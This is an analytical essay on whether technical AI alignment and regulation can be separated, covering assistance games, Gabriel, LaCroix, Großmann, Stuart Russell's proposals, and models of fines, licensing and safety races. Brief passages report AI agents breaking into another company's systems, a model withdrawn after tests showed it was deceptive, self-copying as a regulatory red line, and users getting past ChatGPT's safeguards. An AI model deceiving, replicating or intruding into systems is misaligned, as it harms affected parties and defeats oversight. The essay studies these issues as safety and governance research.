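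Standard assistance games have the same structure, since both players maximize an expected sum of rewards. Suppose a designer wants an assistant never to reveal a shopper's medical purchases and scores any breach at −100. If the assistant maximizes the sum of everyone's scores, it will still reveal the purchases when doing so makes 101 other people better off by 1 each. A larger penalty raises the total benefit needed to justify a breach, but it doesn't give the shopper a right to privacy.

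*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes up Gabriel's doubt from the technical side. The data for different targets varies in cost and reliability, which affects which methods are feasible. A company can record clicks for almost nothing, but to learn whether customers still like their boots a year later, it has to ask them. A technique that needs a great deal of data is therefore better suited to clicks, even if its inventors had no view about what the assistant should value.

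Learning values from people doesn't avoid the normative question either. Gabriel asks whose behavior the system should learn from, and whether to include people who are clearly unethical. He also discusses the founding work on assistance games as a form of alignment with revealed preferences, the preferences people show through their behavior. Some of these preferences harm the person who has them, some are malicious, and some reflect what people have learned to expect after a life of deprivation. Because people can also intend harm, he thinks there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions "no matter how good an AI is at following them."

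Gabriel supplies part of a decent defense of the simple thesis. He allows that it may still express a good design principle, since we want technology that is compatible with many values, provided that researchers deliberately build for it. Independence would then be a goal for engineers. His doubts are also based on reinforcement learning as it was in 2020. Developers have since trained language models using written principles, which can contain prohibitions as easily as goals. This makes it easier to state new values later, although a model may weigh a written prohibition against other considerations.

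Gabriel's distinction leaves out why a company would adopt the values an assistant ought to have, even if philosophers could settle what those values are. Gabriel asks who has the right to choose the principles and proposes looking for fair ways to choose them, but a company could still ignore a fair choice. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) adds that most technical discussion concerns one person and one agent, and that researchers also need to think about alignment with a society. So Gabriel's work counts against the independence claim and leaves the coverage claim open.

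### Whose interests count as part of alignment

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to treating the designer's choice as external to alignment. He starts from the economics of delegation, where a principal assigns a task to an agent, and describes three ways the result can go wrong. The system's formal objective may poorly represent the real one. The people relying on the system may be unable to see or check what it does. Or the system may serve some people's interests at the expense of others'. He calls these the objectives, information and principals axes of alignment.

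On this account, the commission-seeking assistant is misaligned along the principals axis even if it does exactly what the company wants. It makes no sense to call a system aligned without saying for whom. LaCroix thinks Gabriel's distinction hides this, because choosing the right values and encoding them both concern the system's objective. A dispute over who gets to choose the values is about authority, and better ethics or better code won't settle it.

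LaCroix contrasts "shareholders," who create, deploy, use or profit from a system, with "stakeholders," whom it affects. End users and regulators count as shareholders, so the shopper and the company fall into the same group, opposite the small bootmaker who drops down the list. He allows that the groups overlap and that their members' interests may conflict.

Defenders can reply that widening the definition of alignment doesn't change who can do which job. No theorem can settle whether the bootmaker's losses should count. A result that holds for any human player is also useful to an institution that hasn't decided whom a system should serve. LaCroix accepts much of this. He says his account complements technical work, and he lists assistance games among the formal treatments of the information axis. The dispute would hardly matter if it were only about the word "alignment."

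His stronger point is that the axes interact. He says that they have "analytical separability, not empirical independence," which nearly grants the scope claim but rejects the independence claim. A more accurate objective may require a more complex system that outsiders find harder to check. Serving more people makes the objective harder to define. In predictive policing, software directs officers to areas with many past arrests, and the extra officers make more arrests there, which the software then treats as evidence of crime. The residents harmed by this are the people least able to correct it.

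LaCroix also proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He calls this a structural claim, not a theorem. His contrasting case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which had an easily formalized goal and few direct stakeholders. If he is right, the division of labor works best for narrow tools and worst for the general assistants that alignment researchers worry about most.

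One response is to seek agreement on a fair procedure for setting a system's objectives, since people will never agree on the objectives themselves. LaCroix attributes this view to later work by Gabriel with Geoff Keeling. Such a procedure would give regulators something definite to require. Suppose a panel of shoppers and shopkeepers agreed on the assistant's payoff. LaCroix answers that the written payoff could still be a poor proxy for what they meant, and that they might be unable to tell whether the company had used it. People with more power and expertise would also have more influence over the panel. These problems are reasons to doubt that a fair procedure is enough, and good reasons to pair it with audits.

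### Why success may not carry over to society

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that "alignment does not compose," meaning that success at one level of organization doesn't guarantee success at the next. A clear target doesn't ensure that anyone can build a system that meets it. A system that meets its target may cause problems when combined with others, and a well-behaved group of systems may still do harm once people and institutions react to it.

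The shopping example can show this without a bad designer. Suppose returns are free and ten thousand shoppers each have an assistant that serves them faithfully. Each assistant orders boots in three sizes and sends two back, because that gets its shopper the best fit. The small bootmaker pays for twenty thousand returns and closes. Many of the shoppers would have given up the extra sizes to keep the shop open, but changing any one order would not have saved it, so each assistant made the right choice for its shopper.

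Großmann also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the ethical principles that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Organizations of several such agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore show that current safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups. The stronger claim, that perfectly aligned parts can form a harmful whole, rests on arguments like the one about the bootmaker, and economists have long known of similar cases.

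A defender of the division can answer that this is why regulators are needed, since they could let shops charge for returns, and that no one claimed assistance games would fix retail. Großmann largely agrees that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures. He argues mainly against people who expect alignment to be solved once and for all, after which AI development could safely continue.

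Even so, his argument implies that this division would require more of regulators. The bootmaker would still close even if the coverage claim were true and regulation made every designer benevolent. Regulators would have to watch how systems interact after release as well as how companies design them. They may also have to act faster. Großmann gives the example of a public body that has always accepted written comments from anyone. The number stayed manageable because comments took time to write, until AI made it easy to send thousands.

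### A problem that each profession leaves to the other

Another worry is that, in practice, researchers and regulators could each reasonably leave it to the other to check whom a system serves. An alignment researcher may assume that regulators will decide this, while a regulator who hears that experts have certified the system as aligned may assume that the experts have already dealt with it.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a gap of this kind in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*. They write that technical methods take the objectives as given, while research on AI as part of society concentrates on governance and evaluation. In their reading of the literature, little work covers both. They don't claim that either group believes the other has finished the job. That worry is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

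This worry also has a fairly simple remedy. A regulator could require the company to file a document stating whom its assistant serves, which outcomes count toward the payoff and how much weight commissions get. Researchers could state in each paper whom a guarantee protects and who is responsible for meeting its conditions. These steps wouldn't make the company honest, but they would let each profession see what the other had left undone. The worry is therefore a stronger argument against dividing the work carelessly than against dividing it at all.

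Zhang and colleagues prefer to treat technical alignment and the governance of AI designers together, using incentive compatibility. Rules are incentive compatible when people or machines that pursue their own interests under them produce the result the rule-maker wants. Their example is dividing a cake between two greedy agents. If the agent who cuts the cake has to choose second, it does best by cutting evenly.

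They have AI agents in mind, but the same idea can apply to the company. In the earlier case, boots suit the shopper half the time and the company earns 5 per sale. Buying without asking was worth 5 to the company and asking her first was worth 2.5, so it didn't ask. Now suppose the company forfeits the commission on any returned pair and pays 1 for handling. If she returns every bad pair, buying without asking yields $\frac{1}{2}(5) + \frac{1}{2}(-1) = 2$, so the company does better by asking. If she returns only a fraction $r$ of bad pairs, buying without asking yields $5 - 3r$, and the company asks only when $r$ is above about 83%.

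This rule can work without changing the company's motives or how the assistant learns. But whether it does depends on how often people return boots they dislike, and the company has some influence over that through the design of its returns page. A lawyer drafting the rule and a researcher studying the assistant would both need to know that rate.

### What the probabilities show

A simple calculation helps to compare the value of the two kinds of work. Let $b$ be the probability that a designer is benevolent, or at least behaves that way because the law gives it reason to. Let $g$ be the probability that a system is safe if its designer is benevolent, and $m$ the probability that it is safe otherwise. Then

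$$P(\text{safe}) = b\,g + (1-b)\,m.$$

The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Case | $g$ | $b$ | $m$ | $P(\text{safe})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.753 |
| Better technique | 0.999 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.759 |
| Better regulation | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.832 |
| Better technique that also obeys bad designers | 0.999 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.729 |
| Better technique with limits no designer can remove | 0.999 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.789 |

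Cutting the technical failure rate by nine-tenths adds only 0.006 to overall safety, while raising the share of benevolent designers, $b$, from 70% to 80% adds 0.079. The technical gain is small because the example starts with a technical success rate, $g$, that is almost perfect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that regulation matters more, since a small increase in $g$ raises overall safety by 0.7 times as much and a small increase in $b$ raises it by 0.79 times as much, which makes their effects nearly equal point for point.

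That starting point is generous, given what assistance games can currently do. If $g$ were 0.5, raising it to 0.6 would add 0.07, while raising $b$ from 0.7 to 0.8 would add only 0.03. So the calculation supports regulators' work most strongly if alignment research has already largely succeeded.

Großmann stresses that even rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. If $g$ is the chance that a single conversation goes safely, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 prevents 9,000 failures in every million conversations with a benevolent company's assistant. That is a large benefit to the people concerned, even though the change in $g$ looks small in the table.

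The independence claim applies to $m$. A system built for a bad designer might be safe because it doesn't do what it is told, so the harmful plan fails. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about future AI that is much better than people at virtually every intellectual task. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants to use such a system to seize power needs it to pursue their goals reliably, and alignment research aims to make that possible.

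Ball and Hackemann (2026) raise a related concern in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They see politics becoming more authoritarian and a few powerful actors dominating the AI economy, and they worry that alignment methods could be misused. They still think alignment research is necessary to prevent serious harm, and they don't want it to stop.

If better technique lowers $m$ from 0.2 to 0.1, overall safety falls to 0.729, below where it started. The improvement in $g$ adds 0.0063 to overall safety, and with 30% of designers not benevolent, a fall in $m$ of just 0.021 cancels that gain. The size of the real effect is unknown, and it surely differs between a company that wants larger commissions and a group that wants to seize power.

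Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment needn't, in principle, increase the risk of misuse. A technique might instead reduce it, for example by making an assistant refuse to conceal a commission no matter who gives the order. If that raised $m$ to 0.3, overall safety would reach 0.789. But the designer usually controls the training and would have to leave the refusal in place, so a limit of this kind may itself depend on regulation.

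In either case the technical work changes how much regulators have to achieve, so the independence claim is false. With the more obedient technique, they would have to raise $b$ from 0.70 to about 0.73 to keep overall safety at 0.753. With the built-in limits, $b$ could fall to about 0.65 before safety dropped below that level. A researcher choosing between the two techniques would be making part of the regulators' decision for them.

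## Stuart Russell's writings and testimony on misuse and regulation

Stuart Russell is the best-known advocate of assistance games, but he doesn't present them as a complete answer to AI safety. Since 2019 he has treated designers who misuse AI as a separate, unsolved problem. His views have shifted on when governments should act and where they could enforce rules.

### Dr. Evil and overuse

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) explains assistance games to general readers and discusses AI designers in its last chapter, "Problem Solved?" Russell writes that regulation might be painful for the software industry but would be "intolerable for Dr. Evil," a villain plotting world domination from an underground bunker. He adds that criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would also have reasons to get around limits on the design of intelligent machines.

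Russell worries most that such schemes would fail. Dr. Evil might give a badly designed machine evil objectives and access to weapons, then lose control of it. A more careful villain is a harder case for the framework, because he could make himself the human player and keep control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see this danger in alignment techniques that work.

Russell cites computer crime as evidence that such people are hard to stop, pointing to a report that estimated over two billion victims and an annual cost of around $600 billion. He still thinks regulation is worthwhile, just as laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial superintelligent systems to destroy malicious ones. Russell would use every tool available, but he would rather prevent malicious systems from appearing at all. He suggests starting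 with an international campaign against cybercrime that expands the Budapest Convention, an existing treaty.

Russell pairs misuse with overuse, in which people hand so much work to machines that they can no longer run their own civilization. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he says that this handover has begun and that people's mental abilities will weaken as it continues. A well-designed machine might refuse to take over so much, but people may not want it to refuse. Russell writes in his 2022 essay that we may build systems "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be." This could happen without anyone intending harm. For example, the shopping company could drop the questions its customers find tiresome, and after some years few customers would know how to judge the quality of a boot.

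Russell thinks the remedy for overuse is cultural, not technical. If so, dividing the work between technical alignment and governance largely fails to address the problem. The designer is giving users what they ask for, so a better method of learning preferences might only make overuse grow faster, and a regulator who checked whether the assistant served its users might find nothing wrong.

In his 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell states a theorem that a robot with uncertain objectives is "provably beneficial." In the closing summary, he calls misuse and overuse "completely unsolved." He made a similar point in written testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, published by his Berkeley research center as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023). He wrote that none of the approaches to safe design he lists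 there, including assistance games, deals with bad actors who deliberately deploy unsafe systems. This comes close to the scope claim, but he offers it as a warning, not as a defense of the theorems.

### Companies that mean no harm

Russell's most frequent real example of a harmful system comes from social media companies, which are not villains like Dr. Evil. In *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by changing its users than by learning what they like. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm can get more clicks by making users more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

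He presents this as a machine pursuing a badly chosen objective. That fits only the first version of Korinek and Balwit's story about Mark, in which the developer is dismayed by the harm. In the other version, the developer knows about the harm and changes nothing. Russell touches on that version when he tells senators that the algorithms are simple but "protected by very large corporations," though he doesn't separate the two cases.

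Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praises the case Russell's book makes about superintelligence but criticizes its chapter on misuse as alarmist. The review cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers. It also mentions a reply that older versions of YouTube's algorithm were much worse. It concedes that a careful reader will notice that Russell knows most of the objections.

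The criticism is partly fair, because Russell's claim about polarization goes beyond his evidence. By 2023 he was more cautious, telling senators that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggested manipulation and that the companies' secrecy prevented large experiments. He asked Congress to give researchers access to the platforms, which would help settle the question. But the review's criticism concerns how much harm today's systems do. It doesn't address his proposals for regulating more capable systems, which face other objections.

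### Design templates before rules

In 2019 Russell thought governments had nothing specific to require yet. He wrote that a rule that AI systems "must be safe and controllable" would have no force, because the terms had no precise meaning and engineers had no widely known method for ensuring safety or controllability. He asked readers to imagine that researchers had later proved his approach sound and used it to build useful products, including personal assistants that people could trust with their credit cards.

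Regulators could then specify design templates. Software would have to conform to a template before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet, much as an app has to pass tests before Apple will sell it. Vendors could propose other templates if they proved that these met the safety and control requirements. Professional codes and university courses would include the same methods.

Such a template would protect the shopper only if it specified whom the assistant must serve. If it required only that the assistant solve an assistance game, the company could comply by making itself the human player.

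Russell keeps the same order in his 2022 essay and adds a reason to expect progress. He argues that economic incentives would tend to favor strict standards early on, because one company's failure would damage whole industries. He sees a small version of this in the automated checks that phone apps have to pass.

The phone example is less encouraging than it looks. Apple runs the store that most apps on its phones come from, and it profits when customers trust the apps there. An AI company that runs its own model and serves customers through its own website doesn't need a store's approval.

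The argument also works better for some harms than others. A spectacular accident frightens customers away from every company, so the whole industry has a reason to prevent it. An assistant that steers shoppers toward products that pay a commission does damage that is harder to notice, and competitors that do the same have no reason to complain. Earlier in the same essay, Russell doubts that the market can sort good uses of AI from bad ones, partly because some of the harm falls on outsiders.

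Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that Silicon Valley strenuously opposes regulation of any kind, and he hoped it wouldn't take "a Chernobyl-sized disaster" to overcome this opposition. He still thought rules would come eventually, including bans on designs that consistently manipulate people's preferences.

Russell was "less sanguine" about enforcement. In the 2022 essay, he writes that the next Dr. Evil might "remove the safety catch" and deploy a machine that destroys the world he hoped to rule. Russell notes that the societies in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* solved this problem by banning intelligent machines altogether. He hopes something less drastic will be possible if institutions first learn to deal with malware.

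### The 2023 Senate proposals

When Russell testified in July 2023, the templates still didn't exist. In a footnote, he said that assistance games were "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as one. He also thought nobody could yet write a rule prohibiting only the systems that threatened human survival. But he no longer thought governments should wait, because public attention had created an opportunity and the spread of freely available models would make enforcement harder.

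Russell started from the principle, used in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, that a provider must show a product meets safety criteria before selling it. If a provider can't show this, he wrote, "so be it." He added that sandwiches are regulated far more than AI.

Russell proposed licensing AI providers and registering their hardware, their software and possibly their largest training runs. A new federal agency would write detailed rules, since the technology changes too fast for Congress to keep up. Researchers would get access to systems that interact with large numbers of people. Everyone would have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. An international body would coordinate national rules.

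Russell also said a system should be withdrawn from the market immediately, and its provider possibly fined, for behavior such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping someone develop biological or chemical weapons, or defaming real people. People often call such prohibitions red lines. Providers would also need a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to do so if, for example, the system began to replicate. He described these requirements as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

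Russell's basic safety requirements would do little for the shopper. The shopping company could register its assistant, label it as a machine, install an off switch and cross none of the red lines, and the assistant could still pursue commissions. Research access would help more, because outsiders could measure whether the assistant favored boots that earned a commission. Elsewhere in the testimony, Russell points out that stock markets and real estate depend on independent auditors and notaries to keep people honest. He was discussing disinformation, but an independent auditor of recommendations would come closer to what the shopper needs than anything on his list.

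Russell also expected the red lines to affect research. Developers can't promise that a system will never copy itself unless they can predict and control what it does, so a strict rule would push them to learn how. He had earlier written that technical progress makes regulation possible, and this effect of regulation on research is a further reason to reject the independence claim.

### Proofs and numerical risk limits

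Russell co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) with 16 others. The paper holds that developers should prove their systems meet safety requirements. A verifier checks the system against a safety specification and a world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. The certificate may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

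Developers would have to provide this evidence above some level of risk or capability. Society could then use what the paper calls a societal risk curve to set numerical limits on how often per year it will tolerate harm of a given size. As an invented example, a regulator might accept one wrongly ordered pair of boots per thousand orders, but the theft of all the customers' card details no more than once in ten thousand years.

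Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can establish limits like these. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. In another of their examples, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and they conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. That word matters. If failures come at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ per million miles, the chance of seeing none in $m$ million miles is

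$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda m}.$$

A car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing this test. To bring that chance down to 5%, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. For a limit of one failure per billion miles, it would have to drive about three billion. Testing is therefore impractical for rare disasters, which matter most. The result may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

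Current estimates of extinction risk from AI are far above any limit a regulator would be likely to set. Russell told NDTV that the heads of leading companies put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50% if they succeed in building superintelligence. These are personal judgments of the overall risk, while risk limits usually apply per year. Even so, a 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. That is roughly 10,000 times a limit of one in a million a year, which would itself be a loose standard for human extinction.

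Großmann's point that such guarantees depend on the world model applies to the shopping assistant. Suppose its specification allows at most 5% of purchases to leave the shopper worse off. As in the earlier example, the company assumes that 4% do, when the true figure is 50%. Under that assumption, the verifier would correctly certify an assistant that buys everything without asking.

But Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to overestimate possible harms where feasible, so the company would have to justify such a low figure. An auditor could also compare the figure with the record of returns. A standard assistance game includes neither safeguard, and the company can set the prior without explaining it to anyone.

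The paper also says that the specification should express society's limits on risk, ideally chosen by "collective deliberation," which would take one of the most important decisions away from the designer. Someone would still have to make companies comply. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them globally, but they concentrate on the technical side and refer readers elsewhere for the politics, so the paper follows the proposed division of labor fairly closely.

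### Company incentives in 2026

In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that the chief executives of AI companies could not stop "unilaterally." This is the problem facing a designer who would accept a rule that bound every firm but can't follow it alone.

In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to pace its progress. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell compared slowing down to driving toward a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track," meaning that nobody could release a system before showing it was safe, and he thought Amodei was calling for this too. Russell found it heartening that the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with Amodei, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump had not.

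In Russell's paraphrase, AI companies were telling governments that their plans would quite likely kill everyone and asking governments to stop them, and governments were responding with tax breaks. He wanted the United States and China to agree on minimum standards, as countries did when they banned the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, however, Russell describes "a substantial attempt underway to forestall regulation" in the United States. He says American companies disclaim all liability for harm and face little regulation beyond a few state disclosure requirements. He rejects the argument that regulation would let China pull ahead, because Chinese companies already need licenses and have to pass government tests to get them.

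These remarks don't flatly contradict his 2022 view that incentives favor early standards. That argument depended on failures that hurt a whole industry, and one occurred in 2026, when OpenAI lost control of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Several industry leaders then supported some form of restraint. OpenAI also dropped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

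The prediction was less accurate about timing. By Russell's own account, the United States still had no strict standards even though companies were already selling very capable systems. This may be partly because an industry can benefit from a rule while each company benefits from delaying it. A company may also support regulation in general but oppose a bill that would cost it money.

Russell therefore accepts only half of the coverage claim. He thinks regulation can control ordinary companies, and he told the Senate that he strongly disagreed with people who called AI impossible to regulate. But he doesn't assume that governments will act, and he has long doubted that they could stop Dr. Evil even if they did.

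### Systems that serve everyone

Russell also proposes to limit misuse through the design of an AI system's objective. *TI pioneer*, an interview by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, summarizes his view that a system should never be completely sure of its objective, and that when it lacks knowledge, it should act in the interests of all humanity, not only its user. The summary presents this as a cure for chatbots that flatter people with false answers.

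The idea is also relevant to designers. An assistant that gave weight to everyone would have a reason to refuse Dr. Evil, and it would count the small bootmaker's losses when it recommended boots. But the company would still decide how much weight to give each person, unless someone else set or checked the weights.

The company might also have trouble selling an assistant that considers everyone's interests. A shopper may prefer one that is loyal to her alone, especially if she suspects that everyone else has one, and the company could lose her to a competitor that sells it. So even if researchers work out exactly how to write a payoff that covers all humanity, companies may not keep using it unless the law requires them to.

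InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a secondhand account in Ukrainian of Russell's interview with The Information, reports that he considers perfect alignment unattainable and regrets introducing the term. He reportedly thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as a single step after which people can leave a system to run on its own. This view fits assistance games, in which the machine keeps learning what people want. According to the same account, he also calls for certification before release, which fits the view less well because the certificate for an assistant that keeps learning would have to cover how it learns.

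### Chips that refuse unapproved software

Since 2023, Russell has proposed enforcing safety through hardware to address the "Dr. Evil" problem of deliberate misuse. He told the Senate that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible," but only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments might be able to require that computers check each piece of software before running it and reject anything that fails. According to ERR's summary, he now sees this as the only solution to freely available models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

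The simplest check would look for a digital signature from an authorized producer, as many web browsers already do. Russell prefers a stronger version in which the software comes with its own proof of safety, a method called proof-carrying code. Finding the proof may take the producer much work, but the hardware can check it quickly. The new machines would run only software they could confirm was safe, whereas today's machines run anything they don't recognize as malicious.

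A signature might stop Dr. Evil from running a stolen model with its safeguards removed, because the altered copy would no longer match the signature. It wouldn't stop the shopping company from getting a license and signing an assistant that pursues commissions. A proof would protect the shopper only if the safety rule covered unfair recommendations, and nobody has a general mathematical definition of those.

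One objection to signatures is that whoever authorizes producers also decides whose software can run. A government could refuse its critics, or an established company could lobby to keep rivals off the list. Russell acknowledges that licensing authorities could be "cumbersome and potentially restrictive," and he favors proofs partly because they don't require such an authority. But someone would still have to write the rule that the proofs must satisfy. Older machines would also keep running any software until they wore out.

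Russell told senators that the internal workings of large language models are largely impossible to understand, so developers would probably also struggle to prove much about them. A strict version of the check might exclude the most widely used AI systems. He called the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users."

The proposal blurs the division of labor because it uses engineering to enforce rules, which is normally a regulator's job. The check could bind a designer who would ignore any law, which makes the coverage claim more plausible for the worst cases. The proposal also makes technical work and governance depend on each other. Regulators couldn't require the stronger check until researchers knew how to produce the proofs, and before that someone would have to decide what a safe system is and whose safety counts.

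## Economic models of fines, audits and competition between developers

Russell's hardware check is meant for people who would ignore any law. The shopping company is easier to deal with, because it will stop buying boots without asking once asking is more profitable. For a company like this, the coverage claim holds in theory if regulators can make asking more profitable, and simple economic models show what that would take.

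### How large a fine has to be

In the earlier example, the company earns 5 per order if its assistant buys at once and 2.5 if the assistant asks first, and half of the purchases made without asking harm the shopper. Suppose a regulator fines the company $F$ for each harmful purchase made without asking and detects each one with probability $q$. Buying at once then yields $5 - 0.5qF$, so asking is more profitable only if

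$$5 - 0.5qF < 2.5, \quad \text{or} \quad qF > 5.$$

| Share of harmful purchases the regulator detects | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 |
| One in six | 30 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 5 |

A bad purchase costs the shopper 10, and a fine equal to her loss deters the company only if the regulator detects more than half of bad purchases. If the law caps the fine at 30, three times her loss, the regulator has to detect more than one in six. At a detection rate of 10%, the company would still earn 3.5 per order after fines, which is more than it would earn by asking.

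Competition can raise these thresholds. Suppose shoppers find questions tiresome, and a company that asks while its rivals don't loses 40% of its customers. Asking now yields only 1.5 for each original customer, so $qF$ has to exceed 7. The company would expect to lose fewer customers by complying if it trusted the regulator to hold its rivals to the same rule.

The wording of the rule matters as well. A company can avoid a fine for buying *without asking* by adding a confirmation screen that shoppers click through. If they all do, the rule changes nothing for either side. The regulator could instead fine every harmful purchase, whether or not the shopper approved it. If she approves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of bad purchases, asking yields

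$$2.5 + \varepsilon\,(2.5 - 0.5qF).$$

When $qF$ is above 5, the company earns less the more carelessly the shopper clicks, so it has a reason to write a clear screen. But this rule also makes the company pay when a shopper simply changes her mind, and harm from a purchase is harder to prove if the shopper agreed to it.

### Detection and alignment research

The detection rate depends on the share of orders the regulator audits and how often inspectors recognize a bad purchase when they audit it. With a cap of 30, the product of these two rates must exceed one-sixth. If inspectors recognize one bad purchase in three, they must audit more than half of all orders. With a tool that recognized five in six, they would need to audit just over one-fifth.

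Such a tool would have to reveal what the assistant had inferred about a shopper and what it was trying to achieve when it placed the order. Alignment researchers are working on how to reveal both, so the fine depends on their progress, which contradicts the independence claim.

Technical alignment work can also help the company profit from breaking the rule. Suppose the fine is 30 and the regulator detects 20% of harmful purchases. Buying without asking the shopper yields 2, which is less than asking first would yield, so the company asks. Better preference learning may let the assistant identify the shoppers who will complain and ask only them. If the detection rate among the rest falls to 15%, buying without asking yields 2.75 on their orders. Breaking the rule is then more profitable than following it for those orders, even though the law and the number of inspectors haven't changed.

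The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, as a shopper's losses to commissions often are.

### Harms too large for a fine

Suppose a company with assets of \$1 billion wants to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing \$100 billion in damage. The expected damage is \$1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only \$10 million. It would refuse to spend \$50 million on a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would save society 20 times its cost. Raising the fine to \$100 billion wouldn't change its decision. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

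A fine also comes after the harm. A company can compensate a shopper whose card details it lost, but it can't restore a life, and no one could collect a fine after human extinction.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe deployment, even when the risk is existential. The same misalignment could cause either a moderate accident or a catastrophe, and a developer can't reliably tell beforehand which. In the example above, suppose the flaw also had a 10% chance of causing an \$800 million accident. The company's expected loss would rise to about \$90 million, and it would pay for the precaution. This argument is persuasive for flaws that usually cause small accidents, but liability for small accidents does nothing about a flaw that appears only in a catastrophe.

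Customers also put some pressure on firms to make their products safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many types of accident. It makes an exception for catastrophic risk, citing a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

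Licensing before deployment avoids both problems with fines. It can prevent the harm, and the penalty for failing is the loss of future sales, which any company can bear. Suppose a reviewer approves every honest assistant and rejects most biased ones, which buy without asking. The company earns 2.5 per order with an honest assistant and 5 with a biased one, but nothing if its assistant is rejected. Submitting the biased assistant then earns more on average only if its chance of approval is above one half. The reviewer therefore needs to catch just over half of biased assistants to make the honest one more profitable.

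That result depends on refusal being final. In practice the company would replace the assistant with an honest one and apply again. If this cost it only a tenth of the selling period, and $m$ is the chance that the biased assistant gets through, submitting it yields

$$5m + (1-m)(0.9)(2.5),$$

which exceeds 2.5 whenever $m$ is above 1/11. The reviewer would have to catch more than 10 in 11. Cheap resubmission thus turns a lenient requirement into a demanding one.

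In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers impose much the same penalty. If a team that ignores safety is found out, nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. This works only if somebody is able to expose such teams.

### Racing to finish first

Competition can make developers cut safety even when an accident would ruin them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical model of this, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

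A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working system, $1-e$ if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same $s$. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by $1/\mu$ per unit of safety given up. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. On the other side, it has a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own project more dangerous. No team gains by changing its safety alone, a situation known as a Nash equilibrium, when the two effects balance:

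$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses $s = 0.5$ when there are two teams and $s = 0.2$ when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Every team would prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by being slightly less careful than the others.

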